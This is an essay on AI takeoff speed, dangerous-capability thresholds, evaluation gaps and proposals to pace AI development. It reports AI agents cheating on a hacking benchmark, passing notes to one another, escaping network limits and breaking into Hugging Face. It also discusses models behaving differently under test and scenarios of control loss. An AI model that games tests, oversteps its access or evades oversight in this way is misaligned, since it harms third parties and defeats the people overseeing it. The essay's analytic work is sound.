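Companies have to judge newer models from question-and-answer tests, expert opinion and small studies. Anthropic already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold, for known chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for novel ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in capability in advance.

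Attackers probe networks every day, so a gradual rise in AI's hacking ability will probably appear first as many small incidents. Biological attacks are very rare, so even if AI's ability to help with them rose smoothly, there might be no publicly known incidents until a serious attack. The need for materials and practical skill should delay such an attack, but there would be few warnings in the meantime.

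### Thresholds, margins and test intervals

Leading AI companies have safety frameworks that tie precautions to capability thresholds. A company describes an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises stronger security or stricter controls once a model has it. Tests can underestimate a model's abilities, and precautions take time to prepare, so a careful company also leaves a safety margin by setting a warning level below the threshold.

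A margin works only if the company tests a model while its capabilities are within that margin. AISI's data on hacking show how easily a model could pass through the margin untested. Like METR, AISI tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, but it requires 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

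Suppose a company considers a model dangerous once it can do 40-hour hacking tasks and sets its warning level at 20 hours. The company tests its models every six months, and the latest one scores 19 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Score at the next test |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 32 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 times | 46 hours |
| 3 months | 4 times | 76 hours |

In the first case, the company gets its warning before the model reaches the threshold. In the other two, the first test to show that the model has passed the warning level also shows that it has passed the threshold, even though progress is smooth in all three. A company that had chosen this margin in November 2025 would have had to revise it within three months because AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell.

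The margin also has to cover the time the company needs to respond. If better protections take three months to prepare and a model's ability doubles every 4.7 months, the company has 1.7 months to detect that the model has reached 20 hours, so it would have to test about every seven weeks. If ability doubled every three months, even continuous testing would leave no time to spare. The company would need a wider margin, which would mean taking expensive precautions with models that were still some way from being dangerous.

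More frequent tests would not help with a true jump. If one change in training method took a model from 10 hours to 80, there would be nothing in between to test. If the rise happened gradually during a long training run, the company might catch it by testing unfinished versions. As the newer version of Mythos Preview shows, the company would also have to keep testing after the run, not only when it released a product.

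Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the world in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators in real time, with systems that can detect discontinuities as well as project trends. They also suggest deciding in advance which results should make governments reconsider their plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects alone or automating more than half of AI research. By the autumn of 2026, AI had a one-week time horizon, and Claude's share of Anthropic's research was 26 per cent. On these measures, the closest available, both thresholds were about one doubling away.

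Outside checks also take time. METR's view that Anthropic's models might have crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July did not appear until 5 November, nearly four months later.

### What keeps an ability out of sight

A test can miss an ability because the testers did not give the model enough resources. AISI normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens per hacking task so that it can compare results over time. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks under this limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the limit. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit. AISI acknowledges that its limit understates ability, but a developer who used a similar limit and didn't check further might honestly report that a model lacked a skill it had. An attacker with more money or better software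 around the model would then be the first to discover the skill.

Tests can also become too easy to measure a model's full ability. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks even with the limit, so it could be capable of much harder ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. When testers rebuilt the test with flaws from the previous three months, the score fell to 39 per cent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The original test could not have distinguished this model from a far better one, and the lower score suggests that the perfect one overstated the model's ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws.

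Replacing a test that is no longer useful takes longer as models improve. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every 4.7 months, it will about double while such a test is being built. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years. Some AI systems also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, so a reassuring result may not predict what they would do in ordinary use.

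Even when a developer knows what its model can do, outsiders may learn only the conclusion, as with METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. METR found it hard to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hid. Lorica notes that even METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

Dangerous capabilities are hardest to see in unreleased models. A company can use a new model for its own coding and research as soon as training ends, when no customers are there to notice what it can do. If the model is dangerous, an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy it, or it could act against the company's wishes, all before the public knows it exists. Giving government testers early access helps a little. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before OpenAI launched it, but the public did not see the results until 1 December.

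Keeping a dangerous model off the market can prolong the time before outsiders learn what it can do. OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-6 Astra gave it time to strengthen its safeguards, but it also lengthened the period in which only OpenAI and those it chose to tell knew about the model's capabilities. A company can avoid this by announcing a capability before it releases the model, but that is mostly its own choice. The faster AI research goes, the more a company could do with such a model before it had to tell anyone outside.

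## Whether visible warnings lead to protection

If each AI system is only a little more capable than the last, people should encounter most dangers in a mild form before a severe one. Many researchers therefore conclude that gradual progress is safer than a sudden jump. That conclusion depends on people noticing the mild form, understanding it and changing what they do in time. Companies and governments had several chances to do this in 2026.

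### What small steps make possible

As Barnett argues, small steps let developers correct misbehaviour while the damage is still limited. If several developers have systems of similar strength, people can also use one developer's systems to detect and stop another's.

A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe, may also persuade people of a danger when arguments did not. There are some encouraging examples from other technologies. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 the US Congress tightened the rules for all new drugs, although American regulators had never approved thalidomide. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, governments took only five months to agree on a treaty requiring early notice of nuclear accidents.

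These cases are famous partly because governments acted, so they are poor evidence of how often warnings work. People also don't always need an accident before they take precautions. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to hold off on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, before any such experiment had hurt anyone. But few laboratories could do this work, and few of them had a commercial reason to continue.

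### How small steps can mislead

Suppose a regulator approves any AI system that is at most 10 per cent riskier than the one before. After 16 approvals, the newest system could be about 4.6 times as risky as the original, although no single decision looked unreasonable. A developer who wanted to make the same change in one step would have to justify all of it at once.

Competition discourages people from objecting. *What if we just didn't build AGI?* describes how everyone might privately consider a race reckless, but nobody wants to urge caution while the others "surge ahead". OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that either could fall behind by waiting a few weeks. Many developers of similar strength may help people contain one bad system, but the competition also makes each developer more reluctant to slow down.

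People can get used to harm. If hackers steal slightly more data every month, companies may treat the losses as a normal cost of business, and no single month gives lawmakers a reason to act. Each year without a disaster also makes earlier warnings seem exaggerated, even if the danger is growing.

Lessons from weak systems may not hold for strong ones. If Yudkowsky is right that an AI may behave differently once it can hide everything from its operators, years of good behaviour by weaker systems would be misleading evidence of how the first system with that ability will behave.

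*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control, so even a slow rise in capability can be dangerous if safeguards improve even more slowly. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that neither quantity has an agreed unit and that a widening gap does not by itself prove that control has become inadequate.

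### Catastrophe without a jump

Some researchers think people could lose control of their future through many small changes. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano starts from the difference between what people can measure and what they want. For example, a police force could train AI to reduce reported crime, which is not the same as preventing crime. As AI gets better at improving such figures, companies and governments rely on it more, until their systems are too complicated for people to correct.

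Christiano also describes a second path, in which training happens to favour systems that seek influence. These systems cooperate as long as people can replace them. Then a war or some other crisis causes many automated systems to fail at once, and people cannot regain control. The loss of control is sudden, although the capabilities behind it grew gradually.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if no AI seeks power. Governments have had to give their citizens some attention because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work and its owners paid most of the taxes, a government could neglect its people with little consequence for itself. People with less income would also have less political influence, which would make it harder for them to protect the income they had left.

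The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), distinguishes a single decisive catastrophe from accumulative risk. Society might survive manipulation, cyberattacks or economic disruption alone, but together they could weaken institutions so much that society collapses after a shock it would once have withstood.

A test of hacking ability would give no warning of most of this. Governments would have to watch other signs, such as how much of their revenue comes from taxing people's work, or whether their agencies could still operate without AI. They would also have years to respond, for instance by taxing AI's owners more heavily. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore define permanent disempowerment strictly. Delegating decisions to AI does not count while people keep the right to decide, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement. But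 people might lose these one at a time, with no single loss alarming enough to provoke a response.

Smith has become increasingly sceptical of the focus on an intelligence explosion too. Almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. The accounts of gradual catastrophe give one reason to agree with him, because slowing AI research would not by itself stop people from handing over too much to systems that already exist. Speed still matters, since an explosion would leave much less time to correct any mistakes.

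### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could hack, but nobody had told them to attack another company. OpenAI later described two months of increasingly serious warnings in a technical report.

| Date | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
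|---|---|---|
| 8 to 26 May | Tried to get online through an internal software store during training, left notes there for one another, and eventually succeeded | One team noticed some of the activity |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network during a hacking test | Staff investigated an alert but advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the software store, after taking administrator control of it in June | Took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests |
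| 8 to 13 July | Got online by a new route and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19 to 20 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Stopped the test and made the connection to Hugging Face |

The agents were trying to cheat on a test of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Of the tasks they discussed in their notes, 93 per cent were from this unsolved group. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might have the solutions, gained administrator-level control of one of its computing clusters and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

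Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew who was behind the attack. By then it had stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This is some evidence that defenders can use AI to contain other AI, although safeguards meant to prevent misuse hindered them in this case.

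Barry (2026) points out in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that experts and hacking benchmarks had already indicated that leading models could carry out such an attack. OpenAI also had direct evidence of what its agents were doing. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and that senior staff who handled incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' notes.

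#### What changed afterwards

OpenAI stopped the test, locked away the research model and ended all training and use of it by 25 July. The company then restricted network access and began to monitor models' written reasoning in much more of its research. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

However, staff had also received an alert in June and let the test continue. The monitoring may therefore matter less than OpenAI's new default that staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

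OpenAI kept developing stronger models after the intrusion. On 19 July, a second unreleased model regained administrator control of the software store, using material the earlier agents had left behind. That model belonged to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced six weeks after disclosing the intrusion. OpenAI says it trained the two models differently in the later stages.

Outsiders could check only part of OpenAI's account. According to Redwood Research, its chief scientist and two METR staff spent six days at OpenAI, focusing mostly on 7 to 13 July. Their inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so it was poorly placed to explain why the first warnings had not led to a stronger response. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a call for fuller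 outside scrutiny of such events. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the incident raised questions about who is liable.

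People also disagreed about what the intrusion showed. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes many people becoming far more alarmed about AI. Newport's *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* blames reckless experiments, arguing that OpenAI took an ordinary kind of AI agent, added dangerous features and removed restrictions. Both interpretations support safer testing, but someone who accepts Newport's has little reason to want slower AI progress in general.

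### Proposals to slow AI down

Several proposals to slow AI appeared in the same months, but not all of them were responses to the intrusion. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that the AI Futures Project wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew what its agents were doing, so the project was responding to a forecast.

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They argued that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

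The intrusion probably drew attention to the letter, but the letter was mainly about a future acceleration. OpenAI replied that the world may need to pace AI at some point. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz wrote that the request should be uncontroversial, because it would be too late to prepare once pacing was needed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, became more cautious during 2026. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) criticised people who had called for extreme action without enough evidence. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted companies to slow down, partly because he had already seen AI advancing much faster since about the summer.

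Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation in November:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A speed limit would prevent fully automated self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one.
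- The government could block risky training, as part of controlling the overall pace.

He still opposes a general pause. He thinks that AI can be built safely, that the benefits are great, and that democracies must not let authoritarian states get there first.

A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six much stronger generations a year. If each were twice as capable as the last, capability could still grow 16- to 64-fold a year. The rule would also need to define "much stronger" carefully. A company that improved its systems by 10 per cent at a time might never have to wait, even though eight such improvements would more than double its AI's capability. To prevent this, regulators would have to count all the progress since the last wait.

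Critics objected for different reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but did not trust the industry to police itself. Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce risk, so the company's motives don't justify rejecting the whole plan, though they are a good reason for someone else to write and enforce the rules.

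Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In September the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks included this. An incident channel could spread news of a warning shot quickly, but it would not oblige either government to respond.

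Of all these responses, only the repairs at OpenAI and Hugging Face clearly followed an event. The companies made these repairs within days, mostly to address how this intrusion had happened. Forecasts and trends led to much broader ideas, but by early December these were still proposals or voluntary commitments. One incident cannot establish a rule, but this warning led to repairs much more readily than to restraint.

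### Whether a pause stores up a jump

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) that developing advanced AI sooner could make takeoff slower, partly because there would be fewer spare chips to speed it up. The same reasoning counts against a pause. Suppose companies buy enough chips for their largest training run to double in size every six months. If governments banned larger runs for two years and companies kept buying chips, the first run after the ban could be 16 times as large as the last one before it. Without the ban, people would have seen three systems of intermediate size. If researchers also found better algorithms during the ban, the jump in capability would be even larger.

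A ban on larger training runs does not have to end all at once. Governments could instead let the maximum size double every three months. If companies' chips still allowed a doubling every six months, the limit would catch up with what the chips could support after two years. This would avoid a sudden 16-fold jump, but training runs would grow twice as fast as usual during those two years and end up as large as if there had been no ban.

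A pause of this kind gives people more time with weaker AI and less with stronger AI. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how they would use the time. Safety researchers may learn most from powerful systems and prefer the extra time later, but governments may need it earlier to pass laws and train inspectors.

The overhang might also be smaller than in this example. Companies buy chips because they expect better models to earn more money, so a long ban would weaken their reason to buy. Governments could also limit chip production. But a ban that only some countries observed would let others catch up. An overhang would exist even without a pause, since companies could still move chips from serving customers to training.

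### Acting at a threshold or before it

Rules that take effect at measured thresholds suit people who expect gradual progress at a moderate pace. awestover quotes an article in *Science* that recommends "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". If AI never reaches the milestones, such rules impose very little burden. But if capability jumps or rises very quickly, AI may pass a threshold before anyone tests for it.

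People who expect a sudden jump in capabilities, or who think alignment has to work the first time, have more reason to act before any threshold is crossed. One such action would be to delay superintelligence until 2040. If these people are wrong, the delay would deprive the world of years of benefits. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Governments would also need far-reaching powers to enforce the delay.

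Limits on automated research make sense if progress is expected to be continuous but very fast, and they also appeal to some sceptics, including Narayanan. If the research loop proved weak, a ban on running it without people would barely hinder companies, because they would still need those people. But if a single step produced a dangerous system, a waiting period would begin only after that system existed. Limits on research also wouldn't stop gradual disempowerment by AI already in use.

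In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor favour general resilience and argue that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies. For instance, hospitals could practise working without AI, and software companies could fix flaws faster. These measures would be useful on almost any view of takeoff. But if takeoff is faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, society may run out of time to adapt, and backups would offer little protection against an AI able to outwit the people who maintain them.

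Whether to act at a threshold or earlier depends partly on how long each measure takes. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and train inspectors. If the length of hacking tasks that AI can do doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it will grow about 34-fold in that time. To be ready for AI that can do 40-hour tasks, the government would have to start when AI could do only about 70-minute tasks and the danger still looked remote.

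An order to stop a training run, by contrast, could take effect within hours if the law already allowed it and inspectors knew where the chips were. Governments could therefore create this power early, based on a forecast, and use it only once a threshold was crossed. The July letter asked for something similar. If the forecast was wrong, governments would have paid for inspectors they did not need, and a future government could abuse the standing power to halt AI projects.
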